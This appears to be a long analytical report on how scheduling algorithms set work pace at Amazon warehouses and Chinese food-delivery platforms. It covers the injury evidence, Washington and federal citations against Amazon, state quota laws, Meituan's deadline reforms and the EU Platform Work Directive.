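With v = 1 and λ = 0.01, the best rate is 266, which happens to be the real average. If v doubles for the peak season, the best rate rises to 316.

| Rule | Picks per hour, v = 1 | Picks per hour, v = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared penalty, λ = 0.01 | 266 | 316 |
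| Squared penalty, λ = 0.02 | 241 | 266 |
| Flat penalty of 1.5 for each pick above 216 | 216 | as fast as the station can run |
| Hard limit of 216 | 216 | 216 |

Doubling λ along with v would keep the rate at 266 through the peak, but no finite λ brings it down to 216, because the penalty on the first few picks above that limit is almost zero. A flat penalty keeps the rate at the limit as long as the penalty exceeds the value of a pick. Once a pick is worth more, the penalty no longer restrains the scheduler. The robotic warehouses' extra sprains and strains were most pronounced in peak weeks, so workers most need the limit in the weeks when a rule like this would fail.

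The hard limit reduces output. Picking the same number of items takes about 23% more working hours at 216 an hour than at 266. At an assumed labour cost of $30 an hour, the cost of each pick would rise from about 11.3 cents to 13.9. That increase would be a real expense across billions of items, though few customers would notice it in the price of a parcel.

Those extra hours also complicate the case for the limit, because the people who work them can be injured too. If risk is proportional to picks, as the 19.1% implies, each picker is injured less often, but the total number of injuries stays the same, spread over more people. If risk falls by only 3 to 4%, picking the same volume would injure nearly a fifth more people in total, ignoring the risk in whatever the additional pickers would otherwise have been doing. The limit reduces total injuries only if risk rises faster than the number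 of picks, for instance because a back recovers overnight from 1,940 picks but not from 2,398.

That is plausible, and the job-rotation trial provides some weak evidence for it, but showing it would require an experiment with an enforced limit and enough workers to measure the effect on injuries. In 2020 the Soteria team proposed a randomised trial of its own recommendations, and in 2022 Core AI wrote that only a carefully designed experiment could credibly measure the effect of pace. None of the documents that Amazon gave the committee shows that the company ran such an experiment.

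## Washington State's citations and the laws on warehouse pace

Outsiders can also use ergonomic scores to audit a workplace without touching the software that sets its pace. Washington State's Department of Labor & Industries (L&I) tried this with Amazon. Starting in 2020, it inspected warehouses in DuPont and Kent and a delivery station in Sumner, and issued four citations over repetitive movements and fast work. Amazon appealed all four and won in 2024.

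The state had no rule on how much a person may lift or how often, because voters had repealed one in 2003. L&I therefore relied on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards". One of the DuPont citations went beyond particular jobs and listed the pace of work itself as a violation. According to testimony published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, that was a first in the history of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety alongside state agencies like L&I.

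In March 2022, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2022) also cited Amazon at Kent. Ten items in the citation covered ten jobs, and an eleventh alleged that Amazon's monitoring and discipline pushed people to keep up a very high pace without enough recovery time. A single $60,000 penalty covered all eleven items. The suggested remedies included vacuum lifts, height-adjustable platforms, job rotation, and setting the pace of each process from an ergonomic risk analysis. At a picking station, that last remedy would amount to a regulator asking for the limit E ≤ c.

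L&I took three visits to collect the data. In the *Department's Opposition to Motion to Stay Abatement* (2022), it complained that Amazon's representatives had interfered with almost every part of the inspection, and said it had needed a court order before the last visit. It also said it had collected more data than in any of its earlier ergonomics inspections.

### Ten jobs at Kent

The state hired two physicians and an ergonomics researcher to assess the building. In *Declaration*, Harrison, Rempel and Harris Adamson (2022) judged all ten jobs hazardous, seven for the lower back and three for the arms and hands. Rempel and Harris Adamson had worked on the pooled studies of carpal tunnel syndrome, so they knew the limits of what the hand scores could predict.

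| Job | Main instrument | Threshold | Found at Kent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unloading trailers by hand | NIOSH lifting equation | index of 1, reached at 5 lb | 79% of items weighed more |
| Unloading with a "destuffer" conveyor | NIOSH lifting equation | 15 lifts a minute | 15.6 a minute |
| Stacking pallets | NIOSH lifting equation | 3 lifts a minute for items up to 7.5 lb | 10.6 a minute |
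| Pulling loaded pallets | Ohio push and pull guidelines | 44 lb of force for moderate risk, 53 lb for high | 29.9 lb on average |
| Stowing, picking, packing single items (three jobs) | ACGIH limits for hand activity and arm fatigue | load acceptable for a woman at the 25th percentile | average item "well above" it |
| Sorting items into orders | Lumbar motion monitor | high probability of back risk | reached in every weight class |
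| Scanning outbound parcels | NIOSH lifting equation | 15 lifts a minute | 19 a minute |
| Loading trailers | NIOSH lifting equation | no safe load at this rate after an hour | 12 to 15 lifts a minute |

The lumbar motion monitor is a device that workers wear on their backs. It records how fast and how far they bend and twist, and a statistical model then estimates how closely the job resembles jobs with many back injuries.

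Some of these results are far above any reasonable threshold. If the lifting index for unloading reaches 1 at 5 lb, it reaches about 5.8 at 28.9 lb under the same conditions, and a quarter of the loads weighed more than 28.9 lb. NIOSH's experts agree that nearly everyone is at higher risk when the index is above 3.

The frequency results are harder to use. Above 15 lifts a minute, the equation allows no weight at all, so it classes 15.6 and 19 both as unsafe and gives no way to compare them. That is enough for an inspector, but the state can't use it to estimate how many injuries slowing the job to 14 lifts a minute, or to five, would prevent.

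The published numbers don't establish that pulling pallets at Kent was hazardous. The average pull was well below the Ohio threshold for moderate risk. Harrison and colleagues also calculated, from tables published by the insurer Liberty Mutual, that workers should pull such a load over the average distance at most once every two minutes, but they didn't report how often anyone at Kent did it. Some pulls may have been much harder than average, for instance when a wheel stuck.

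The declaration gives a conclusion about picking, the job that matters most for robotic warehouses, but not the figures behind it. The experts wrote it before the trial to oppose a delay in fixing the hazards, so the full measurements may well have been better than the summary.

The destuffer is a good example of load transfer. Amazon had presented it as an engineering control, meaning a change to equipment that reduces risk. Harrison and colleagues found that it removed some awkward postures, added others, and "dramatically increased the rate of work". An auditor who scored only posture could have counted the machine as a partial success.

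Amazon's ergonomics standard recommended ten assessment tools, including the NIOSH equation and the ACGIH limit. The experts called the standard well designed but saw no sign that managers at Kent had followed it. The site's representative described using RULA and REBA, whose scores change little with pace. Most of the site's remedies were coaching and stretching. Workers complained to the safety committee that time spent on the stretches shown on their screens counted against their rates.

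The experts' remedies applied directly to the software. They proposed setting the pace of stowing and picking from the ACGIH limits, and programming the storage system to put heavy items on shelves about 30 inches (76 cm) above the floor. For sorting, they proposed a lift rate that kept the NIOSH index at 1 or below. Imposing such limits on a scheduler doesn't require knowing how it works.

### Injuries in the building

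The usual measure of serious injuries in these cases is the DART rate, the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers that lead to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer. At Kent, the rate fell from 14.5 in 2017 to 10.5 in 2021. Amazon called this a substantial reduction, but L&I's ergonomist disagreed because musculoskeletal injuries had gone up and down without a steady decline.

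Both descriptions leave out a change in the mix of injury cases. Cases with days away from work fell from 265 to 145 even though total hours worked grew by 16%, while cases with restricted duties or a transfer rose from 104 to 164. Severe injuries may have become rarer, or Kent may have become better at finding light work for injured people.

How bad Kent looks also depends on the comparison. For 2020, Harrison and colleagues gave rates of 6.3 for all of Amazon's US warehouses and 9.0 for those with at least 100 workers. For the industry, they gave 4.0 for all warehouses and 1.9 for large employers' warehouses outside Amazon. Kent's rate that year was 10.5, about 1.2 times the highest of these rates and 5.5 times the lowest.

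The experts also surveyed 51 workers. About half rated their exertion as somewhat hard or worse, and 61% felt at least moderately fatigued at the end of the day. Eighteen had been in pain during the past week, and ten of those had at least some difficulty keeping up because of it. The sample is small, but the survey covers fatigue, which a score for one lift can't measure. Shifts lasted ten hours, longer than the working day most of the instruments are designed for.

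### The appeal

Under Washington law, an appeal doesn't suspend the duty to fix a hazard. Amazon asked for a suspension from the Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, the state agency that hears challenges to L&I's decisions. The board refused the request for the DuPont warehouse in July 2021. Amazon then argued in federal court that having to fix hazards before its appeal was decided violated its right to due process, and a judge rejected the argument in March 2023, according to GlobeSt's *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade* (2023).

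The trial over the citations began in July 2023. According to The Columbian's *Trial pits Amazon against WA in warehouse worker safety showdown*, L&I suggested changes such as new equipment and formal job rotation but didn't demand any particular one. Amazon argued that its employees worked at a comfortable pace and that its own changes were already reducing injuries.

Judge Stephen Pfeifer vacated all four citations in July 2024. According to Amazon's account in Insurance Journal (2024), he found too little evidence that the pace of work in the company's warehouses was hazardous. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that he also thought Amazon had a robust health and safety program and found L&I "unpersuasive" in linking the high injury rates to specific jobs.

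L&I asked the full board to review the decision, and in October 2024 the board declined without explanation. The department then planned to appeal to superior court, which can retry the case using the record of the 2023 trial. No ruling from that court appears to have been reported by December 2026. The outcome binds later cases less than the headlines suggested, because the board left the case out of its *2024 significant decisions* and tells lawyers not to cite decisions outside that list as if they were significant.

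### From a risk score to a proven hazard

The experts' declaration scores individual jobs but gives injury rates only for the whole building. Picking could therefore score badly in a building with many injuries without having caused them. L&I counted 119 musculoskeletal disorders at Kent in 2021, or about 12 per job if spread evenly over the ten jobs. A job with 50% more risk than the others would average 18 cases a year, but an ordinary job would have 18 or more by chance about one year in 16.

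Five years of records would make the difference much clearer, with 90 cases against 60. But over that time people move between jobs, equipment changes, and a shoulder that fails during packing may have worn out during two years of stowing. Showing which job caused an injury requires the worker's history of tasks and rates, and the employer holds most of that information. When L&I asked about Kent's safety practices, Amazon refused in writing and called the request overly broad.

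Good scores run into a further problem of causation. If workers above a limit have RR times the injury rate of those below it, and the relation is causal, then

share of their injuries due to the higher exposure = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

In the pooled carpal tunnel data, workers above the 2018 ACGIH limit had 1.99 times the rate of those below the action limit, which implies that about 50% of cases in the higher group came from the extra load. For the Revised Strain Index, the ratio is 1.45 and the share is about 31%. So even where the evidence is best, the chance that a particular worker's injury came from the extra load is about 50% or less.

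But the same figures mean that slowing the job could prevent a third to a half of the cases among people above the limit. This seems more relevant to a law about hazards, which requires removing conditions likely to cause harm, whoever is harmed. L&I argued along similar lines in its petition for review. It said it had proved that Amazon could reduce injuries by changing its equipment, processes and expectations, and it accused Amazon of blaming workers for the results of its own decisions. L&I added that it had never prosecuted a case with "even a remotely similar level of injuries".

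The judge heard months of testimony, so his decision deserves some weight, but he did not find that the scores are invalid or that Amazon's pace is safe. The state had the burden of proof, and on pace it had to establish something that Amazon's own economists had failed to settle with millions of worker-days of data.

A numerical limit in law would have spared the state most of this dispute. Federal rules cap noise at 90 decibels averaged over an eight-hour day, and an inspector who measures more doesn't have to show that anyone lost hearing. With a similar cap on the lifting index, 19 lifts a minute would have been enough to prove a violation. The state would have had to argue that the index predicts injuries only once, when it wrote the rule, rather than in every case.

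L&I kept citing Amazon during the trial, over a warehouse in Spokane and delivery drivers in Sumner. It argued that the Sumner drivers had too little time to lift properly or accept help loading their vans, according to The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace WA regulator says*. This argument is useful in a case about pace because an inspector can time the safe method and compare it with the time allowed. Amazon appealed the Sumner citation too.

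### The federal citations and settlement

Congress repealed OSHA's ergonomics rule in 2001, a few months after the agency issued it, so federal inspectors also rely on a general duty clause. In January 2023, the US Department of Labor announced citations at Amazon warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York (*Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*), and OSHA later cited seven more sites.

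In its New York citation, the US Department of Labor (2023) described workers at a delivery station in New Windsor who lifted packages at high frequency from the top and bottom of carts, and others who reached for high shelves. It proposed a penalty of $15,625. The citation contained no scores, unlike Washington's, for which experts had measured the jobs and calculated limits. The department listed the NIOSH equation, REBA, RULA and the Snook tables (limits on lifting and pushing based on what workers find acceptable) as methods Amazon could use for its own assessment. An employer could meet that request with RULA alone and learn almost nothing about pace. The department also proposed more breaks, job rotation and fewer repetitions.

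In December 2024, OSHA and Amazon settled all ten cases that were due for trial in 2025. Under OSHA's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), the agency withdrew the citations at nine sites and kept one, for a warehouse in Waukegan, Illinois. In that citation, OSHA now says that Amazon didn't sufficiently follow its own policies for moving televisions, such as using pallet jacks or lifting in pairs. Amazon admitted nothing, and the penalty for that citation rose from $15,625 to $145,000.

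Amazon's main duty under the agreement is to assess risk. Its corporate ergonomists screen each type of process and examine the riskier ones in more detail. A trained person at each site then writes an assessment for that building. Sites must update the assessment every year, and sooner if a change in the process increases the risk. In principle, a new scheduler that sped up picking could trigger an early update. Sites must also adopt known, feasible measures that materially reduce the risk.

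However, the agreement doesn't specify a measurement tool, a maximum score or a maximum pace. The corporate assessments cover types of building rather than each process at each site. This is a reasonable way to examine shelf heights, but a poor way to examine work rates that vary from site to site.

Amazon's spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2024) that the settlement required no new measures. The settlement's wording largely supports this, since most of the duties are ones Amazon "shall continue" to perform. The US Department of Labor emphasised that it could now enforce those duties in court. This is a real change, because a company can drop a voluntary program at any time.

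The agreement also changed how OSHA handles complaints. If a worker reports an ergonomic hazard, OSHA usually emails Amazon first, and the company has two weeks to reply with its risk assessment and planned measures. OSHA does not inspect if the reply satisfies it that Amazon has addressed the hazard. This process could get a worn mat replaced or a missing step stool supplied faster than a citation would. It is less promising for disputes about pace, because OSHA would begin with the company's own assessment.

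At New Windsor, where OSHA had objected to the high shelves, Amazon reported that it now favours lower shelves and rotates people between jobs. The agreement lists such changes at five of the cited sites but includes no injury figures to show what they achieved. OSHA and Amazon were to discuss injury trends twice a year, and neither seems to have published a report on compliance. The agreement expires in December 2026 unless both sides extend it.

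### Laws on quotas

Five states have taken another approach by regulating the quota, the amount of work a person has to finish in a given time. California's law, which took effect in 2022, requires warehouse employers to tell each worker in writing what the quota is and what happens if they miss it. Workers can ask for their own recent speed data. A quota may not prevent anyone from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law.

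New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed with similar laws. WorkCompCentral describes New York's as a ban on quotas that increase the risk of injury, but most of its provisions cover disclosure and breaks, like California's. Minnesota's law also requires the state to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. New York passed a second law, the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, which addresses strain directly.

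| Law | In force | Disclosure | Breaks | Pace | Measured strain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, quotas | 2022 | yes | yes | only if a quota conflicts with safety law | no |
| New York, quotas | 2023 | yes | yes | indirectly | no |
| Minnesota, quotas | 2023 | yes | yes | high injury rates trigger an investigation | no, but a separate law requires ergonomics programs |
| Washington, quotas | 2024 | yes | yes | only if a quota conflicts with safety law | no |
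| Oregon, quotas | 2025 | yes | yes | indirectly | no |
| New York, injury reduction | 2025 | no | no | if an expert recommends slower work | yes, through an expert's assessment |

None of these laws sets a maximum number of items per hour. Protecting breaks can raise the pace if the quota for the shift stays the same. For example, a quota of 2,400 picks over nine working hours is 267 an hour. If workers take another 20 minutes of toilet breaks, they have to pick 277 an hour the rest of the time. An inspector would need to check that the quota went down along with the working time.

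The clause on safety law in California and Washington could limit pace directly, but a state without a numerical limit on strain has to prove that a given quota creates a hazard. This is the same problem as in the Amazon trial.

Disclosure rules have been much easier to enforce. In 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, $100 each, because the company hadn't given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and denied having fixed quotas. It compares workers with their peers, and the commissioner considered this the kind of system the law was meant to cover.

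A target based on peers is also hard to disclose as a number, because it changes. Harrison and colleagues understood Amazon's target at Kent as 95% of the average rate. If three pickers handle 200, 250 and 300 items an hour, the average is 250 and the target is 237.5. When the slowest picker speeds up to reach the target, the average rises, and so does the target. If this continues, the two slower pickers end up at about 259 an hour and the average at about 273, without any manager deciding to raise the pace. Amazon's wording could also mean that it singles out the slowest 5%, as the Soteria papers describe. In that case, someone is always at risk of a warning, however fast the group works.

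Washington first enforced its quota law against a different company, Safeway. In *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025), L&I announced fines of more than $26,000 for a Safeway warehouse that enforced strict and frequently changing quotas, often by tracking workers' toilet, meal and rest breaks to the minute. The case shows that an inspector can detect such a system from the employer's records, without estimating anyone's risk of injury.

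### New York's duty to assess strain

New York's Injury Reduction Act comes closest to using ergonomics as a legal check on pace. It applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. A qualified ergonomist must evaluate the risk factors for musculoskeletal disorders, according to ADP's *New York Adds Protections for Warehouse Workers* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *New York Offers Model on Amazon Warehouse Safety if Law Survives* explains that employers must also carry out the ergonomist's recommendations, which could include slower work or lower quotas.

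This avoids much of the difficulty L&I had at trial. The state doesn't have to prove that picking caused a particular injury, only that the employer failed to get an assessment or to act on it. But employers hire the experts, and the law appears to leave the choice of method to them. RULA and REBA often disagree, and an ergonomist who relies on either might never recommend anything about speed.

The law also faced an industry-led legal challenge, which Bloomberg Government's *NY Amazon warehouses at forefront of worker safety legal push* (2025) reported before most of the law's provisions took effect in June 2025. By late 2026, workers were complaining that it had changed little. On 6 October, a coalition of labour and community groups asked the state to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026).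 In early November, the state's labour department opened an investigation into JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers.

Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports the union's view that Amazon has sidestepped the quota law and ignored the one on injuries. The foundation supports the union's campaign, so this is one side's account. It describes Wajdy Bzezi, who repeatedly took items from a metal shelf, developed trigger finger, a tendon condition that locks a finger in place, and couldn't work for nearly a year and a half. The investigation could establish whether a qualified ergonomist has assessed the jobs at JFK8, and whether Amazon followed any advice to slow them down.

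## Delivery platforms that set riders' times by algorithm

Food-delivery riders who are short of time can be injured in seconds if they run a red light or ride against traffic, whereas a fast pace in a warehouse mostly injures tendons and backs gradually. When a customer orders a meal, the platform's software picks a rider and calculates a deadline, and a rider who misses it may lose pay, ratings or later orders. The best-documented cases are Meituan and Ele.me, long the two dominant food-delivery platforms in China. Critics argue that their deadlines shrank partly because riders kept meeting them.

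### How faster trips could shorten the next deadline

The suspected loop starts with a model that uses records of past trips to predict how long a delivery will take. The platform turns the prediction into a deadline, and riders hurry to meet it. Their faster trips go into the records, so when the platform retrains the model, it predicts a shorter time and the next deadline is tighter.

An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose that a trip takes 36 minutes at a relaxed, lawful pace and that nobody can do it in less than 26. Traffic and restaurants are unpredictable, so riders try to arrive four minutes before the deadline. Each month the platform sets

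next deadline = average trip time + 2 minutes

| Month | Deadline | Average trip | Deadline with a floor of 36 | Average trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 38 | 34 | 38 | 34 |
| 3 | 36 | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| 4 | 34 | 30 | 36 | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 | 36 | 32 |
| 6 | 30 | 26 | 36 | 32 |
| 7 | 28 | 26 | 36 | 32 |

Riders aim to finish four minutes before the deadline, but the formula adds back only two minutes when it sets the next one, so the deadline falls by two minutes a month until riders can't go any faster. This can happen without anyone deciding to speed them up. The predicted delivery time is never wrong by more than two minutes, so an engineer who checked only its accuracy would see no problem. Machine-learning researchers call such a prediction *performative* because it changes the outcome it predicts.

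A safety margin of four minutes instead of two would stop the loop at the start and keep the deadline at 40 minutes. A floor of 36 minutes would also stop the deadline from falling further, but riders would still rush by four minutes, so the floor would have to be 40 to let them ride normally. A platform could set a defensible floor by timing a rider who obeys every traffic rule and counting the usual waits at lights, restaurants and lifts.

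The company could also leave rushed trips out of the training data, using location records to find speeding and wrong-way riding. This works less well if nearly everyone rushes, because the remaining trips will tend to be the easy ones, where the food was ready and the lights were green. A model trained on them will still predict times that are too short.

### Shrinking deadlines at Meituan and Ele.me

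In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System" (English translation by the Chuang collective, 2020), based on six months of interviews with riders, station managers and researchers. A former Meituan station manager recalls that the longest time allowed for a 3 km delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. The average delivery time across the industry fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

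Riders made up the time by breaking traffic rules. One in Shanghai rode against traffic on almost every order and estimated that it saved five minutes each time. Another thought that obeying every rule would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. Zhu Dahe (a pseudonym), an Ele.me rider in Beijing, obeyed the rules when he was new and lost pay for lateness every day. Once he knew the roads and was used to riding against traffic, he was rarely late.

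Zhu's experience shows how the loop could especially hurt careful riders. If a five-minute illegal shortcut enters the records as an ordinary trip, the next rider's deadline is based on the shortcut. *Renwu* makes this argument, counting riders' own data among the forces pushing them to go faster. Caixin (2020), a Chinese business news outlet, called it a "vicious cycle" in which drivers race to meet time goals "only to see them reduced the next time around".

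The interviews support this account well in showing that deadlines fell and that riders broke rules to meet them. The claim that rushed trips caused the later cuts is an inference. The station manager remembered three notices in which Meituan told his station to speed up, which sounds more like a series of management decisions than a model shortening deadlines by itself. A model learning from rushed trips would more likely produce many small cuts that differed from route to route.

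Deadlines could also have become shorter for harmless reasons, such as more riders waiting near each restaurant. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better dispatch let four riders deliver the orders that had previously taken five. Some of that gain probably came from less wasted riding, but each rider also delivered 25% more orders.

To settle whether rushed trips shorten later deadlines, the companies could train one model with those trips and another without them, then compare the deadlines. They could also check whether deadlines fell furthest in the districts where riders had sped most the month before. When *Renwu* approached the platforms' algorithm teams, the companies refused to discuss the subject.

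### What the crash figures can support

The Chinese text of the article, in 人物 (*Renwu*), cites police counts of delivery riders killed or injured. Shanghai averaged one every 2.5 days in the first half of 2017, or about 72 in total. Shenzhen had 12 in three months of the same year. In Chengdu, police recorded 196 accidents and 155 casualties over seven months of 2018, about five casualties a week.

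Yao's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons* reports that accidents involving delivery services killed five people and injured 324 in Shanghai from January to June 2019. That is more than four times the 2017 count, but the counts may not be comparable, because the 2019 figure could include pedestrians and other drivers. The number of deliveries also grew. Linking crashes to deadlines would require the number of crashes per million deliveries and a record of how much time each rider had left when they crashed.

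In *Reducing traffic violations in the online food delivery industry*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2022) used questionnaires from Xi'an and linked riders' traffic violations and crashes to the stress of delivering many orders in limited time. They proposed reorganising deliveries to reduce violations. But questionnaires rely on memory, and riders who have crashed may remember more pressure than those who haven't.

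The review *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* finds that most studies in the field are cross-sectional. They measure working conditions and injuries at the same time, so they can't establish which came first. The review considers it plausible, but not established, that platform rules lead to injury through time pressure and fatigue. That seems right. Riders' accounts of speeding to meet deadlines make it hard to believe that deadlines have no effect, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate how many crashes an extra five minutes would prevent.

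Burnout is another possible harm besides crashes. *Life against algorithmic management*, a survey of Chinese riders, found a moderate level of burnout, though here too the algorithm's effect is hard to separate from that of long hours.

### The longest of four estimates

The day after *Renwu*'s article appeared, both companies promised changes. According to Sixth Tone, Meituan pledged an eight-minute buffer, and Ele.me said it would stop punishing riders with good records for late deliveries. Ele.me also let customers choose to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics saw as shifting responsibility to customers.

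Whether a buffer lasts depends on how the company adds it. In the invented example, if the company raised the deadline once, from 28 minutes to 36, it would be back at 28 after only four months. Adding eight minutes to every new prediction would end the loop.

A year later Meituan explained how it set its deadlines. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the company calculates four times and uses the longest:

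deadline = max(model, city, segments, distance)

The model uses machine learning to estimate the time from order details and local supply and demand. Meituan calls the other three estimates "protection times". One allows for a city's geography and traffic, another adds up the usual time for each step of a delivery, and the third depends mainly on distance.

Using the longest of the four times is sensible, and it could stop riders' allotted times from shrinking as they rush, but only if at least one protection time doesn't depend on rushed trips. If the "usual" time for each step means what riders took last month, it will shrink along with the model's estimate. A time based on distance and a fixed, lawful speed wouldn't shrink, but Meituan didn't publish the values that outsiders would need to check this.

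The system also has to get the distance right. One rider told *Renwu*'s sources that it had shown a drop-off as 5 km away when he had to ride 7 km. At 25 km/h, the extra 2 km take nearly five minutes. Other riders received directions that led them against traffic or through a wall.

On short trips, most of the uncertainty comes from the wait at the restaurant. A Meituan rider quoted in *Renwu* described a 1 km order with a 20-minute limit on which he rode so fast that he bounced off his seat. Riding 1 km takes less than two and a half minutes at 25 km/h, so he must have spent most of the time waiting for the food. Riders interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) said that they could report a slow restaurant twice and get six more minutes each time. Another rider in *Renwu* waited 40 minutes for a soup, far longer than those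 12 minutes would cover. The extra time also doesn't apply to the other orders a rider is carrying.

*Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (2021) proposes a dispatch algorithm that minimises riders' waiting time at restaurants while keeping customers' waits acceptable. This reverses the usual arrangement by making riders' time the objective and customer service a constraint.

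### Official guidance and the end of lateness fines

In July 2021, China's market regulator and six other agencies issued guidelines for food-delivery platforms. The guidelines called for more relaxed deadlines and told platforms to judge riders against a middle value rather than the algorithm's strictest result. This protects riders from a target that only the fastest can reach. It doesn't stop rushed trips from leading to tighter deadlines, because when everyone is rushing, the middle value reflects a rushed trip too.

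Meituan said in 2021 that it was working on extra time for bad weather, holiday surges and slow restaurants, and on showing customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute. In June 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported that the company now adds time for red lights, based on the average wait at each junction. It also reported that riders' waiting time per order at restaurants in a pilot scheme was 18% lower than a year earlier, after Meituan gave the restaurants free devices and changed its dispatch rules. The report didn't mention arrival ranges. If the model uses the shorter waits to cut deadlines by the same amount, they won't ease the pressure on riders.

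The larger change is in how late riders are treated. In 2020, a freelance rider who was a minute late could lose half the delivery fee. 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, traces how Meituan gave up these fines. It tried replacing them with service ratings for its dedicated riders in 2022, and in December 2024 it began a trial for freelance riders in Quanzhou. In August 2025 it announced that it would end lateness fines by the end of the year. It now uses a points card modelled on a driving licence across the whole country, and a rider who is late too often must take training or stop accepting orders for a time.

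A fine charges riders for each late order, while the card resembles a hard limit, like the one Amazon considered for picks per shift. Riders now face no penalty for their first few late orders, which should make it easier to stop at a red light. But a rider close to suspension has more to lose from the next late order than before.

Taobao Shangou, the successor to Ele.me, uses a service score instead. Riders lose at most two points for a late order, but those above a certain score earn extra rewards, so lateness can still cost them a bonus. In a December 2026 commentary, 许赛雅 warns that riders will remain under pressure if platforms don't explain how points affect the orders riders receive.

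These changes are now part of negotiated agreements. In March 2026, China's national trade union federation and three other bodies issued guidance on bargaining over platforms' labour rules and algorithms. By 10 November, 18 large platforms in delivery, ride-hailing, parcels and freight had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. The federation plans further local negotiations, because the branches and contractors that manage many riders may not carry out what headquarters promises.

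The only measured effects are on service. According to the local news site 中国宁波网, the share of late orders rose by about 0.8% in some pilot cities after the fines ended, while complaints fell by 12%. The report doesn't give a source for the figures or specify whether 0.8% means percentage points. If 3% of orders were late before, the new share could be 3.02% or 3.8%.

Either way, customers lost little. But the small increase in lateness is weak evidence about safety, because riders may have had enough spare time to slow down, or they may still be rushing. One rider told the same outlet that he no longer panics at red lights, which is encouraging. Another wanted five to ten more minutes per delivery. Comparing speeds, red-light violations and crashes before and after the change would be a much better test, and Meituan presumably has the location data to measure at least the speeds.

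Meituan also pays riders for obeying traffic rules. In 2025 it spent 70 million yuan on nearly 1.28 million of these rewards, an average of about 55 yuan each. Zhu's delivery fee for one trip was 6.5 yuan, so the average reward is worth more than eight trips at that rate.

### Twelve hours on each app

Fatigue adds to the danger whatever the deadline. Meituan's app now reminds riders to rest after eight hours of work in a day and logs them off after 12, but it counts only the time when they have an order. A rider who has an order 80% of the time would therefore reach the 12-hour limit after 15 hours online.

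This limit will affect relatively few people. In a 2020 survey by a Beijing legal aid centre, which Caixin cites, more than 95% of riders worked over eight hours a day and 28% worked 12 hours. Many of those 12-hour days would include less than 12 hours of orders.

A rider who reaches the limit on one app can open another. If two platforms each allow 12 hours, someone who works 16 hours, nine on one and seven on the other, may never trigger a forced rest, even though both companies follow their own rules. It's unclear how many riders do this, but those with the strongest financial reasons to keep working are the most likely to switch.

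Closing the gap requires a shared count of hours. Platforms could report each rider's working periods to a common register, which would alert every app when the rider reached the daily limit. Since a rider may carry orders from two platforms on one trip, the register would have to count overlapping periods only once, so four hours with both apps running should count as four. The register could hold just the times and a worker number, without routes or earnings, but riders would still have good reason to ask who could see it.

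If a platform limits hours without lowering its bonus targets, riders have to deliver faster to earn the same bonus. *Renwu* described weekly bonuses that required 140 or 200 orders with 97% on time. The American laws that protect breaks without limiting quotas have the same weakness. A guaranteed hourly income would reduce riders' need to work for a second app. The ride-hailing companies Didi and T3 wrote local hourly minimum wages into their 2026 agreements, but the food-delivery terms made public so far deal mainly with fines.

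### The EU's duty to assess the algorithm

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers work that people find through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. According to the summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the directive requires platforms to evaluate the risks that their automated monitoring and decision-making systems pose to workers, including accidents and psychosocial and ergonomic risks. Platforms must also check whether their safeguards are adequate, introduce protective measures, and consult workers. They may not use the systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers.

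The directive comes close to creating a legal duty to look for load transfer. The duty applies to the algorithm itself, so a platform can't meet it just by giving riders helmets. But the directive doesn't specify a measure or a threshold, and the meaning of "undue pressure" remains unclear until a court or regulator defines it. Posture scores such as RULA would be little help in assessing a rider in traffic. An assessor could instead compare each deadline with the time a rider needs when obeying the law, count how often riders speed when they are running late, and ask them to rate time pressure separately from the rest of their workload.

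The safety duty also protects only people whom the law treats as employees. Many riders are officially self-employed, so the directive's other main provision matters for safety too. Under that provision, the law will presume that someone is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

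Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

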